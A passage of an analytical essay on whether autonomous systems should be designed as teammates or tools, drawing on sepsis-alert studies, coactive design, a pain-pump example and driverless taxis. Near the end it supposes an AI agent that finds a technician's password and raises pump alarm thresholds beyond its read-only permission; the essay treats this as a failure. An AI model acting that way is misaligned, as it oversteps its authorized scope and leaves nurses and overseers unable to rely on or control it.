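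The survey results make a shortage of HSI specialists plausible, although the survey did not measure their supply specifically. If funders imposed the rule all at once, the same few specialists might appear on many proposals. Someone who joined ten projects could give each only half a day a week. Funders could avoid this by applying the rule first to the most dangerous systems and paying to train more specialists in the meantime.

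Members of even a well-staffed team may misunderstand one another because they use the same words differently. Lenore Zuck, a computer scientist, told the workshop that in the sense of "safe" she grew up with, a system that does nothing is safe. By that definition, a pain pump that never delivers painkiller is safe, although a nurse would call it broken. She added that safety engineers take a somewhat broader view. Signe Redfield, who spoke on the defense panel, was concerned with the safety of both bystanders and the robot itself, which might fall down the stairs. Teams can avoid some of this confusion by writing down the exact loss they want to prevent, such as a fatal overdose.

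Timing is the hardest problem for the proposal. Cooke's panel complained that developers treat the interaction between people and machines as a last resort or a "band aid". A staffing rule requires the application to name an expert, but the expert may arrive after the important decisions or have no power to change them. A funder could instead ask the team to document, by an early milestone, which requirements the expert changed and why. Level 3 of the human readiness scale would be a natural milestone, since a project should have its human requirements by then. Some teams would invent trivial changes, but reviewers can judge a list of changes more easily than a résumé.

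With those limits, the rule looks reasonable for safety-critical systems, though its supporters have less evidence that it would produce better systems. The National Academies committee, which favors mixed teams, says that researchers still need to explore and evaluate how to make such teams work together.

### The test of the sepsis alerts

Sepsis software seems to offer a natural test because TREWS and Epic's model had the same purpose. Nurses and intensive care specialists contributed to TREWS throughout its development, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that this appears to be a major reason TREWS had better results than Epic's model. The article also acknowledges that the systems differ in several other ways.

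The best evidence for TREWS comes from a study by Adams and colleagues (2022) that followed patients at five hospitals as clinicians used the system. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reviews the study, 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. In another 2022 study by Henry's group, patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner, according to *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*.

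Adams and colleagues compared fast responses to TREWS alerts with slower or missing ones, but did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly. Doctors may confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and patients on a quiet ward may be more likely to survive anyway. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the same patients would have died without TREWS.

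The best-known evidence against Epic's first model comes from an earlier study that Wong led in 2021. It was an external validation, meaning that people other than the developers tested the model on patients it was not built from. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

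| | TREWS (2022) | Epic version 1 (2021) | Epic version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 469,419 | 38,455 | 227,091 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 82% | 33% | 60%, fixed by the researchers |
| Warnings that were correct | 38% of those that clinicians evaluated | 12% | 13% to 26%, depending on the health system |

The figures in the bottom row are not fully comparable because the studies judged warnings differently. For TREWS, a warning counted as correct if a clinician confirmed it, and the warning may have influenced the clinician. The Epic studies checked warnings against a definition of sepsis that researchers applied to patients' records.

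Later findings have narrowed the contrast. Outside tests of Epic's first model have produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 2021 result falls between these extremes. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own data and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis.

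In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published a test of the second version at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it was better on every measure at all four. False alarms remained a burden, because staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The researchers did not measure whether the model saved lives. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organizations still used the first.

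The improvement complicates the argument for mixed teams because different data, a different algorithm and local training could account for much of it. Clinicians may have suggested some of these changes, but the study did not examine who designed the models it tested.

### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

The comparison involves only two developers, however many patients each system screened, and they differed in much more than their mix of professions. Performance also depends heavily on the hospital. Epic developed its first model for all hospitals, yet the model's AUROC varied by 0.19 among the four health systems in the 2026 study. Differences in the design team can't explain that variation, because the same developer built the model for all four.

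TREWS also had the advantage that its developers worked closely with the hospitals that used it. Several of the developers helped to evaluate it, while outsiders tested Epic's model. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch hospital's attempt to adopt TREWScore, an earlier system from the Johns Hopkins group. Although a mixed team had built the score, it was hard to transfer because of difficulties with the patient population, the predictors and the definition of the outcome.

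Support after installation is another possible explanation. The TREWS developers answered questions and adjusted the system for months. A company that serves hundreds of hospitals may not be able to do this at each one, even if its design team has the same mix of skills.

In a proper experiment, a funder would give many design teams the same data, budget and task, and randomly choose half of them to receive a human factors engineer and a clinician with the authority to change requirements. The other teams would receive extra programmers of equal cost, so that team size alone couldn't explain a difference in results. Evaluators who did not know which team had built which alert would then test all the alerts in the same hospitals.

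Such an experiment would be expensive because the number of teams matters more than the number of patients. Suppose 50 percent of ordinary teams and 80 percent of mixed teams would produce an alert that met a standard set in advance. The funder would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A smaller difference would require many more teams.

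Hospitals could run a cheaper experiment on a single design change. For TREWS, they could randomly assign some wards to receive alerts as soon as the risk score rose and others to receive them only after a sign of organ failure. This would show whether the clinicians' request helped patients, though not whether mixed teams make better requests in general. Hospitals can already randomize alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or standard care. With the alert, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent without it.

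A funding agency that adopted Cummings's proposal could also test it. If there were too few specialists for every project at first, the agency could choose by lottery which eligible projects had to include one, then compare the finished systems a few years later.

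## What would make an autonomous system a team member

The National Academies committee and *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI agents, both start from a definition of a team by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues. In that definition, a team has two or more members who share a goal, have assigned roles and depend on one another. The committee points out that the definition doesn't require every member to be human.

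Each condition excludes some groups. Two chess players have roles and respond to each other's moves, but they don't share a goal. Twenty people pushing a stalled bus share a goal and need each other's strength, but they all have the same role. According to the committee, soldiers who separately report to an officer and receive orders are not a team either, because their work is not interdependent.

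An observer can check a machine's role and its interdependence with people by watching it work. It is harder to establish that the machine and the people share a goal, and researchers who disagree about machines as team members are often looking for different kinds of evidence of a shared goal.

### Function, intention and appearance

The committee uses a functional test, which considers only what the machine does. In its view, an AI system can be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members, whether or not it wants the team to succeed.

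Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, raised a problem with this test in *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion among specialists that McCarthy (2023) started. A lever and the person who pushes it are separate and have different roles in reaching one goal, but Miller doesn't think of a lever as a teammate. The committee can exclude the lever because it also requires a member to have some autonomy in carrying out its role. A thermostat still qualifies, because it controls the heating by itself and relies on someone to set the temperature. The functional test therefore works better as a scale than as a yes-or-no question. Miller, who accepts that machines can be teammates, also suspected that there is a spectrum.

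A psychological test of team membership is whether the machine intends to cooperate. According to McCarthy, some researchers reject the idea of machine teammates because the systems have limited self-awareness and lack robust mental models, or internal pictures of how things work and what will happen next. People judge each other by intentions, and a colleague who does his job while hoping the project fails is a poor team member. But engineers cannot measure intention in a pain pump, so an assurance argument cannot depend on it.

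Wynne and Lyons introduced the term perceived "teammate-likeness" in 2018 and defined it as the extent to which an operator sees a machine as a benevolent, communicative and interdependent partner "rather than simply an instrumental tool". Because it depends on the operator's impression, two nurses could rate the same pump differently. In McCarthy's discussion, Stephanie Tulk Jesso cited research showing that a human name and voice can make people trust a self-driving car more and think it more competent, although neither improves its driving.

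A pump that follows one fixed rule could seem like a colleague if it greets the nurse by name in a warm voice, even though it works like a tool. A pump that shows her the right question at the right moment on a plain screen would do more teamwork, though it might seem less friendly. The committee considers it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. The functional test is the most useful for assurance because testers can check the result. Teammate-likeness belongs in the hazard analysis because a nurse who overestimates the pump may check the patient less often.

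### The requirements of joint activity

Salas's definition does not cover what team members have to do for one another. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, addressed this by extending the linguist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, highway traffic and football coaching. Their two criteria for joint activity are that the parties intend to work together and that what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and simply put the halves together have worked in parallel rather than jointly.

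*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements. The parties must enter into what it calls a Basic Compact, be predictable to each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground.

The Basic Compact is an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward compatible goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before quitting. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob follows Alice because only she knows the way home. If they agreed on this directly, Alice drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts. If they arranged it only through a friend, Bob may see her turn down several side streets, conclude that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him. A pump that alerts the nurse when a sensor slips off fulfills part of such an agreement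 without intending anything.

Predictability can conflict with adaptability. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operator, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt to it. Suppose the pump began to delay its questions for one nurse because she always dismisses the early ones. A substitute nurse would not know how long the pump had delayed a question.

To be directable, each party must let the others change what it is doing as priorities change. The nurse must be able to stop or override the pump, and the pump's warnings must be able to change what she does next.

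Common ground is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let the parties understand short messages. It covers what they knew beforehand, what has happened since they began and the current state of the work. During an Army exercise, a brigade commander called a staff member to make sure he had noticed an event on their shared display. The display showed the event to everyone, but the commander could not tell from it who had noticed.

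Common ground can also fail while a machine is doing its job well. When ice on a wing makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the automation may compensate without informing the crew. They discover the problem only when the automation nears its limit, and must take over late and unprepared. Alarms set at a fixed threshold are the usual remedy, but Klein and colleagues found that they typically sound too early or too late. Their ten challenges also include the time and energy that coordination takes, since team members must send signals and monitor others.

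In 2004 they thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They imagined machines might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting instructions too literally and missing much of what matters.

Joint activity is broader than teamwork as Salas defined it. Highway drivers, for example, coordinate with strangers even though each only wants to get home safely. A machine could meet most of the four requirements without being on a team, so a designer who rejects the word "teammate" still has reason to design for them.

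### Coactive design

Engineers have often described a machine by its level of autonomy. The best-known scale, from a 1978 study of underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, runs from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that such levels are a poor guide to designing teams. One problem is that "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency, the ability to work without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that could do every part of a job but acted only on command would be fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. The level also depends on how broadly one defines the task. A car that can drive itself around a test course is fully autonomous if the task is to drive the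 course, but not if the task is to buy groceries.

Coactive design, their alternative, starts from the dependencies between people and machines. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines a party as dependent when it lacks some knowledge, skill, ability or resource needed to do an activity competently. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage both these strict dependencies and opportunistic ones. Meeting one need can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way also needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

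Three properties make these relationships work, whether the parties are people or machines. Observability means others can see the relevant parts of a party's status and its knowledge of the task. Predictability means others can rely on its actions when planning their own. Directability means others can influence what it does, by a command, a suggestion or a timely warning. The designer aims for enough of each, since too much information can cause as much trouble as too little.

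The method begins with a table in which the designers break the work into tasks, list what each task demands and rate how well each party could perform it, from doing it reliably alone to being unable to do it. They then rate how much help every other party could give, from essential to none. The designers use these ratings to decide which relationships to support and what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct. After adding a feature, the designers check whether it has damaged another relationship.

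Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The person had to see the obstacle, the answer had to change the robot's behavior, and the robot had to ask before going ahead. If no answer came in time, the robot decided on its own.

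Johnson's group used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, where teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The group tried to automate the grasping and lifting by replaying a recorded sequence of movements, but the robot could not check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. After many failures, the group let the operator step through the sequence and change, repeat or skip any part of it. They used 50 such sequences in the competition's five hose runs. Eight failed, and the operator and robot recovered each time.

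The group won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is weak evidence for the method, because the competitors also had different programmers and walking software, and the winners are the ones recommending it. The trouble with the hose is more informative, because the robot and the people stayed the same and the results improved once the operator could intervene again, although this was not a controlled comparison.

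### An interdependence table for the pain pump

Such a table would suit the pain pump that estimates oversedation and questions the nurse. Unlike an ordinary allocation table, it shows who could help while a task is going well and what information the parties need from each other.

| Task | Who can act | Who can assist | What each must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting oversedation | The pump, continuously but not perfectly; the nurse, when she is at the bedside | A visitor who notices unusual drowsiness | Pump: breathing, blood oxygen and button presses. Nurse: whether the sensors are working |
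| Confirming it | The nurse | The pump, by showing recent trends and its reasons | Nurse: why the estimate rose. Pump: whether the patient responds to his name |
| Stopping the drug | The pump or the nurse | Each backs up the other | Pump: the point at which it must stop without asking. Nurse: that the drug has stopped, and when |
| Calling for help | The pump, or anyone in the room | A colleague who can go if the nurse is busy | Pump: whether anyone has accepted the call. Nurse: which patient it is and how urgent |
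| Restarting the drug | The nurse | The pump, by showing the readings since the stop | Nurse: what caused the stop and how much drug the patient has had. Pump: that an authorized person has examined him |

The confirming row leads to all three kinds of requirement. The nurse has to be able to see the reasons for the estimate (observability), count on the pump to prompt her whenever its signals conflict (predictability), and change what the pump does with her answer (directability). Confirmation also creates a new dependency, like the one between the blind person and the guide dog, because the pump now relies on an answer that may not come.

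The committee proposes dividing the time a system needs to resolve its uncertainty by the time available for the decision. It wants this ratio to stay well below 1. Suppose a patient could come to harm four minutes after his breathing slows, and a nurse takes three minutes to arrive and answer the pump's question. The ratio is 0.75, which leaves one minute for everything else. If the pump stops the opioid before asking, the patient receives no more of it while the pump waits for the nurse.

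Only the nurse can restart the drug. Automating that task would save her a walk, but it would also remove the only step that requires a person to look at the patient before he gets more opioid. Johnson's group made a similar mistake when it replayed the hose movements without checking the grip.

However, the table lists only people who can help. The relative in Goldman's scenario caused the overdose while trying to help, but an analyst who followed the columns might list him only as a visitor who could notice drowsiness. For a safety-critical system, the table needs another column for who can interfere with each task, by accident or on purpose.

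### The National Academies' argument for teaming

The committee holds that designers and researchers should think of AI systems as teammates. Its first reason is that people and an AI system together can meet Salas's definition of a team, with interdependent abilities and roles in a task too complex for any one of them.

A critic can reply that the goal is not really shared. A hospital wants its patients comfortable and alive, its engineers turn that into rules, and the pump follows them. A device that serves its user's goal is a tool, however elaborate its rules are. The committee could answer that employees also work toward goals that others have set. A good employee stands out because she changes her own part of the work when the goal requires it, and a machine might do that to some degree. This answer defends only the possibility, and testing is needed to find out whether a particular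 pump or car does so.

The committee also expects mutual support to make human-AI teams more adaptable. Its evidence includes studies of military teams in training, where the most successful crews communicated clearly and helpfully and took on extra tasks when needed.

Those crews consisted of people, and the committee says it is unclear whether models of human or animal teams suit human-AI teams. A team member has to notice that a colleague is struggling before it can help. People pick this up from a pause or a change of pace, signals that few machines could interpret when Klein and colleagues wrote. The committee describes a software crew member that could communicate with its human colleagues but did not anticipate what they needed to know. Backup also requires overlapping skills, and a nurse who has relied on the pump's estimate for a year may be a poor substitute for the pump. Designers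 therefore have to build and maintain mutual support, whether or not they call the machine a teammate.

The committee's remaining reason is that the need for coordination rises as a machine becomes more capable, for which it cites Johnson, Vignatti and Duran (2020). But the simulated robot that Johnson's group operated in the DARPA competition is a counterexample. A network delay of at least half a second meant the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance, so the group put great effort into walking software that needed no help. Making the robot better at walking removed a need for coordination. The operator still had to decide where the robot should walk, so some of the coordination moved to a higher level, but designers can sometimes choose to reduce it. Since coordination takes time and attention, a pump that stops reliably by itself may serve a busy ward better than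 one that requires discussion of every case.

The committee says a teammate need not be human-like or have equal authority. It treats control as a separate question and reports general agreement that a person should be in charge. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" will still mislead users. Michael Rayo, another participant in McCarthy's discussion, also sees danger in the word "tool". He argues that once a machine draws a conclusion from data, it influences how people think about the problem, and calling it a tool hides that influence. The committee's reasons support designing for interdependence where the work requires it much more than they support presenting the finished product to nurses as a teammate.

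### A map, a search dog and a driverless taxi

A soldier may depend heavily on a map, but the National Academies committee excludes maps from the team because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. A paper map does not change when the soldier takes a wrong turn. A navigation app that calculates a new route ranks higher on the functional scale because its directions depend on what he does. It still has little to do with the rest of his mission, and unless he told it otherwise, it would keep directing him to a bridge that his unit had decided to avoid.

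A search dog comes much closer to being a team member. When a condominium building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in 2021, trained dogs worked alongside soldiers, police and drones whose data people had to process by hand after each flight. A dog has a role that no human searcher can fill in the same way. The handler relies on the dog's nose, and the dog relies on the handler to choose where to search. The dog therefore passes the functional test, though it may fail the psychological one if it is working for a toy rather than to save lives.

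The committee uses animals to show that a team member need not think like a person. It says animals have a "theory of behavior", meaning that they learn what a partner's actions mean in context without attributing beliefs or desires to the partner. Nancy Cooke suggests that we may do better to think of machine teammates as another species. In her slides for *The Future Workforce*, she adds that interaction matters but natural-language communication may be unnecessary, and a dog and its handler work together without it.

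Comparing an autonomous system to a dog working with a handler is useful, but the comparison has a limit that matters for assurance. A handler and a dog train together, and most of what the handler learns about the dog this month will still be true next month. A software update, however, can change a machine's behavior overnight in every copy at once. Operators may then need to train with the machine again, even if the new version is more accurate.

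A driverless taxi that asks remote staff for help is a harder case. Suppose a fire hose lies across the road and the car cannot tell whether driving over it is allowed. The car stops, sends camera images to a remote center and asks what to do. A worker there tells it to wait, go around or turn back. The arrangement resembles the one with Fong's robot, except that the car has a passenger inside and traffic behind it.

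During that exchange, the taxi meets the functional definition of a team member. It drives while the worker interprets the scene. The taxi depends on her judgment, and she depends on its cameras and its ability to carry out her answer. Both work to get the passenger to the destination safely. The interdependence ends once the car is moving again and the worker turns to another vehicle, so the car is a team member for only a minute at a time.

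Common ground is the weak point because the worker joins in the middle of events and sees the current images but not what happened in the previous minute. If a firefighter waved the car back just before it stopped, she may send it forward again. A designer could reduce this risk by attaching a recording of the last 30 seconds to every question, although watching it would delay her answer.

Directability also involves a difficult choice between letting the worker advise the car and letting her override it. If she only gives advice, and the car checks it against its own sensors, a mistaken instruction is less likely to send the car into a pedestrian. But if the car has misread the scene, the check may also make it reject a correct instruction. If she can override the car, she can fix that error, but a delay or a narrow camera view could cause a worse one. The company also has to decide what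 the car does if she doesn't answer. Fong's robot went ahead on its own judgment, which could be unacceptable on a public street, while a taxi that waits may block an ambulance.

The work of coordination can also increase suddenly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 taxis, each of which sends a question to a support center every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering the 500 questions an hour takes 250 minutes of work, which keeps about four people busy. If a power failure then puts out the traffic lights and every taxi starts sending six questions an hour, the 6,000 questions would take 3,000 minutes to answer and occupy 50 people. A center with ten workers would fall behind at once, even if every car worked as designed. A test of one car and one attentive worker would never reveal this problem, so an assurance argument for the taxis has to cover the whole fleet and the center's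 staffing, including on days when many cars need help for the same reason.

### The 2022 verdict and newer systems

In 2022 the committee judged that AI systems fell "substantially short" of the criteria for an effective teammate, and it listed natural language among the remaining challenges. The language concern soon became outdated. Lou and colleagues describe agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. These agents can plan a task in several steps, explain their output, revise their work and keep up a long exchange with a user. Lou and colleagues conclude that AI agents have moved from passive tools to active collaborators.

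The article reviews existing work and proposes a research agenda, but it does not test how well such agents perform in a team. It also identifies problems that better conversation does not solve and may make worse. An agent can give users false confidence by telling them what they expect to hear, and it cannot take full responsibility for a decision the way a human colleague can.

The committee proposes an "over-promise rate," the share of relevant situations in which a system does not perform as people expect. A better system could have a higher rate if its fluent conversation leads people to expect too much of it. Suppose a hospital assistant can handle 90 out of 100 kinds of situation, and the nurses know about eight of the ten that it can't. It falls short of their expectations in two, a rate of 2 percent. A new version handles 95, but it converses so well that the nurses expect it to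 handle all 100, and the rate rises to 5 percent.

The ability to stay within authorized scope is separate from the ability to converse. A team member has to know where its assigned role ends, and its teammates have to be able to rely on it to stop there. For example, a medical resident who explains her reasoning well but changes prescriptions without permission is not ready to work unsupervised.

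An AI agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce false alarms on a ward and lets it read the pumps' records but not change their settings. The agent works out that a higher alarm threshold would help, finds a technician's password in a file and raises the threshold. Afterward it explains clearly and truthfully what it did. By Salas's definition, it has failed to keep to its assigned role. It has also undermined the predictability that Klein and colleagues require, because the nurses no longer know what an alarm means.

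Better conversation would not have prevented this, so machines' ability to converse well is not enough reason to drop the committee's verdict. Lou and colleagues still consider the difficulty of aligning agents with human values and objectives a major gap, because people often struggle to state their own goals explicitly. Fluent conversation has removed one obstacle to teamwork, but a model that can describe its role perfectly may still keep to it less dependably than a search dog does.

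Designers can limit an agent from outside instead of relying on its own restraint. Klein and colleagues described policies that do this without changing the agent's code or needing its cooperation. In the pain pump, a separate controller could refuse to restart the drug until a nurse had identified herself at the bedside, whatever the estimating software recommended. This works well for a machine with few possible actions. A general-purpose agent that can write programs and use other computers has far more ways to exceed its role, and its designers can block only the ones they have thought of or covered with a general restriction. Testers should therefore give it tasks that it could finish sooner by exceeding its permissions, and count how often it exceeds them.

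## What it means to design autonomy as a tool

Designing a machine as a tool starts with working out what its users should be able to make it do. The machine may sense, calculate and act by itself for long periods, as long as it serves a goal its user has set. It doesn't need to be able to negotiate, notice that its user is overloaded or repair a misunderstanding. A dishwasher is a tool in this sense, even though sensors and timers run the whole wash. So is a pacemaker, which keeps a heart beating without further instructions.

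The best-known defender of this view is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who objects to the word "teammate". He thinks designers have wrongly assumed that people must lose control as machines gain autonomy, and he wants them to aim for high levels of both human control and automation.

### Two axes instead of one scale

The ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 rests on that assumption, since each step up gives more control to the computer and leaves less to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterward. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same trade-off in the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. He notes that Sheridan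 was surprised at how seriously people took the original list. The National Academies committee, which disagrees with Shneiderman about teammates, also thinks people have misread the scale as a conflict between human and machine control.

Shneiderman's alternative has two separate axes, one for human control and one for computer automation. A device can be high or low on each.

| Device | Human control | Computer automation | Reason |
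|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | High | Low | The rider does the work and often enjoys mastering the skill |
| Mousetrap | Low | Low | It makes one simple movement after someone sets it |
| Airbag | Low | High | It has to inflate before anyone could make a decision |
| Phone camera | High | High | It adjusts focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture |

The camera does not fit well on a single scale. Its automatic focus and shake correction would put it near the top, but the photographer decides what to shoot and when, which would put it near the bottom.

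The camera scores high on both axes because it divides the work. Shneiderman told the technology blog TechTalks, in an article carried by The Next Web (2022), that designers can automate some tasks heavily while people keep control of creative and personal choices. For any one decision, however, more human control can still mean less automation. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can override its choice by tapping the person on the screen. The two axes describe a whole device well, but a safety engineer also has to know whether the person or the machine controls each decision at each moment.

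The two axes also have no units of measurement. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research, and without them two people can place the same device differently. For example, he cites spell checking as automation that preserves the user's control, while Tong, explaining the same framework, cites a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low automation and low control.

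Shneiderman also sketches a pain pump for each quadrant. The first is a simple drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little control and little automation. The second is more automated and sets doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, although those sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. The third is the usual patient-controlled pump, with a trigger, a lockout and a limit on the total dose. The fourth also has a trigger, but uses sensors and machine learning to set the dose and prevent an overdose. It also explains to the patient why the limits matter, and a hospital control center monitors hundreds of these pumps.

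The high control in the last two designs belongs to the patient. In the fourth, he decides when to ask for relief, but the software sets the amount, and a relative could still squeeze the trigger for him. More control for the patient can also mean less for the nurse. A designer who aims for "high human control" must therefore specify who has control and over what.

Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that depended on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention it, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple safeguard could prevent. On some jets, pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows the plane is on the ground. A tool may therefore block its user's command.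 *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later review of the framework, stresses that the right balance depends on the context, including whether the situation requires quick automatic action.

### Supertools, tele-bots and active appliances

Shneiderman proposes other names for machines that designers might call teammates. One is "supertool," for a machine that greatly increases what a person can do, as a microscope or a bulldozer does. His examples include the Bloomberg Terminal, which displays financial data. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2021 book, Shneiderman reports that more than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year for it. Users arrange its windows side by side and keep them in the same places, so they can find a figure without searching. The terminal helps them make bolder decisions without behaving like a colleague.

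A tele-bot is a device that a person controls, often from far away, even if much of its operation is automatic. With the Da Vinci surgical robot, a surgeon at a console guides instruments inside the patient's body. A drone may hover or fly back to its starting point by itself, but Shneiderman still considers it a tele-bot because an operator directs it.

His example of the Mars rovers shows how much independence a tele-bot may need. At a distance of 100 million miles, a radio signal takes about nine minutes each way, so a rover that radioed Earth from the edge of a drop would wait at least 18 minutes for a reply. It therefore uses its own sensors to detect and avoid the drop, while dozens of operators on Earth control its various systems. The name "tele-bot" makes clear that people are in charge, but an engineer can't learn from it which decisions the rover has to make alone.

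An active appliance lets its user choose what should happen and then carries out the process. For example, a cook sets an oven to bake, sensors and timers manage the heat, and the cook can switch to broiling partway through. Shneiderman groups dishwashers, cars and pacemakers as "supertools or active appliances", so these terms are better as reminders for designers than as strict categories.

The book also criticizes assured autonomy. According to HFES's *Book Review*, one chapter contrasts it with control centers, which Shneiderman prefers. For cars, he imagines regional centers like those of air traffic control, which would manage the flow of thousands of vehicles, track near misses and change speeds to suit the weather. Such centers would keep people responsible for the system as a whole, but they would still need enough staff to respond if every taxi needed help at once.

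### Three objections to "teammate"

Shneiderman's first objection is that the word implies abilities that machines don't have. He draws on Clifford Nass of Stanford University, whose team showed that people respond socially to computers designed to seem human. In 2007 Nass and his student Victoria Groom challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. They argued that because robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self, people might not trust them and would reject them from teams. Shneiderman quotes them as writing, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They thought the label encouraged people to treat a robot as a human teammate, and that people would inevitably react badly when it fell short.

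Nass's experiments can also support the other side. Christopher Miller, the human factors researcher who doubted that a lever is a teammate, argued in McCarthy's online discussion that researchers should at least allow the idea of machine teammates because users regularly treat machines that way. Shneiderman calls a similar inference "Nass's fallacy", because people's willingness to respond socially to a robot doesn't show that a social robot works better than another design. His logic is sound, but only a comparison of the two designs can show which works better.

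The best reply to the first objection is that a teammate need not be human. According to slides that the National Academies published in 2023, an AI teammate should not interact the way a person does, but this doesn't automatically make it a tool. The National Academies committee also sees value in naming the criteria for a good teammate before any system meets them, so that engineers can work toward them.

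This reply works for researchers, who can look up the definition. A nurse who hears that her new pump is a teammate will probably take the word in its ordinary sense. But a name can overstate what a machine does without referring to a team. Shneiderman criticizes Tesla's "Autopilot" because the name may encourage drivers to pay less attention. He also says that users should feel free to call their computers teammates, and directs his objection at designers. His examples support accurate names and honest instructions more clearly than they support a ban on the word "teammate".

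Miller's second objection is that team language obscures who is responsible. Computers are not legally or morally accountable, and he expects that to remain true. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", because the new name makes the pilot's responsibility clear. He says he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame the machine when a computer or robot harms their joint work.

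The National Academies committee replies that a person and an AI system can belong to the same team without being equivalent in their abilities, responsibilities or authority. Human teams already work this way. A medical student may belong to a surgical team and have a real role in the operation, while the surgeon remains in charge and is responsible for the result.

The reply refutes the claim that teaming logically requires shared responsibility. It doesn't show that people will keep the two separate under pressure, and Miller's example suggests that they may not. Yet he expects to blame the computer because it is complex and acts by itself, and renaming it wouldn't change that. The word "tool" can also mislead, by suggesting that the user is responsible for whatever happens. The pilots of the 737 MAX could hardly control software that their manual didn't mention.

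Shneiderman's third objection is that tool designs can provide the same help without these drawbacks. He describes a team that built a rescue robot to interpret its own video and send the operators text messages describing it. A photo or video would have been faster and more detailed. The designers had copied how a person would report instead of using what a machine does well. He adds that wheels or treads typically suit rescue and bomb disposal robots better than a human shape.

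Those examples are evidence against imitating people, which the committee doesn't recommend either. Shneiderman explicitly rejects the "co-active partners" of Johnson and his colleagues, but his requirements are close to theirs. He wants designs to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, while they want machines to be observable, predictable and directable, so an engineer who followed either list would show the operator the video.

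The two approaches differ in what information the machine needs about the person. In coactive design, the three properties apply in both directions, so the pain pump has to detect whether a nurse has accepted its call. A pump designed purely as a tool only has to sound its alarm. If its designers add the ability to detect that nobody is coming and call a second nurse, they have given it a teamwork duty, even if they call it a supertool. Without that ability, the pump doesn't provide the same help.

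The third objection therefore holds when users can see what they need and ask for it, as they can with a camera or a Bloomberg Terminal. It is weaker when the machine has to detect something its user has missed. Shneiderman supports the objection mostly with successful products, which he doesn't compare with versions designed as teammates. He concludes cautiously that designers who use the distinctive strengths of computers "may produce more effective tele-bots".

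### A machine that takes the controls

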